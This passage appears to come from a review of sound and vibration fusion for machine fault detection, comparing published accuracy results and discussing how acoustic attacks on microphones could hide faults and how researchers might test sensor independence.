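| DaSheng | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| EAT | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| ECHO | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| FISHER | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

With four of the six networks, adding vibration made the detector worse than using sound alone. This is probably partly because all the healthy test clips came from a conveyor speed that was absent from training, while many of the faulty clips came from speeds that were included. A vibration detector that mainly reacts to speed would then give the healthy clips higher anomaly scores than the faulty ones, as an AUC of 0.20 implies. An operator could not rely on such a detector if someone attacked the microphone.

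Averaging also leaves the combined score open to attack. Chen and colleagues convert each channel's score to a value between 0 and 1 and average all seven. Suppose a typical healthy clip scores 0.5. If a fault raises the four vibration scores to 0.95 but an attack lowers the three sound scores to 0, the average is 0.54, close to that of a healthy clip.

Results were much better when the system had labelled examples of the faults. It then identified the condition correctly from vibration alone in 72 to 91% of clips, depending on which of six networks it used. Five of the networks identified the dry chain and the misaligned rail almost perfectly from vibration, and better than from sound. All six recognised the loose chain better from sound, so a sound attack that hides a loose chain would be a greater worry than one that hides a dry chain. An operator could use such results to decide which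 sensor to rely on for each fault.

The value of each sensor varies widely between machines. In *Multi-modal cross-domain mixed fusion model with dual disentanglement for fault diagnosis* (2025), average accuracy under unfamiliar working conditions was 78% with vibration, 43% with sound, 29% with motor current and 88% with all three. If that system lost its microphone, switching to a network trained on vibration alone would lower accuracy by at most about ten percentage points. An input that is hard to attack can still be a poor guide to the fault, as the 29% for current shows. *Deep Learning Approach to Bearing and Induction Motor Fault Diagnosis* (2025) reports 95% accuracy on bearings and 100% on motors from sound and vibration together, but the recordings were clean.

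In a test of loosening bolts, *Sparse-LDV Neural Reconstruction with Vibro-Acoustic Evidence Fusion for Early Bolt Preload Loss* (2026) combined a microphone with a laser that measures surface vibration from a distance. The laser alone found 24 of 28 signs of slight loosening, and the microphone supplied the other four. An attack that suppressed the microphone's evidence would make the system miss those four. The test used one specimen and recorded sound and vibration on separate occasions, so it can't show how often both sensors would raise a false alarm together.

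None of these machine studies appears to have included an attack, adaptive or fixed. Researchers could still use the conveyor recordings to answer part of the question about independence without new equipment. Chen and colleagues recorded the same speeds, loads and faults with the loudspeakers on and off, and their data are public. Comparing the vibration channels in the two conditions would show whether ordinary factory noise from a loudspeaker reaches the accelerometers. Testing an attack would require replacing the noise with a sound optimised against both sensors.
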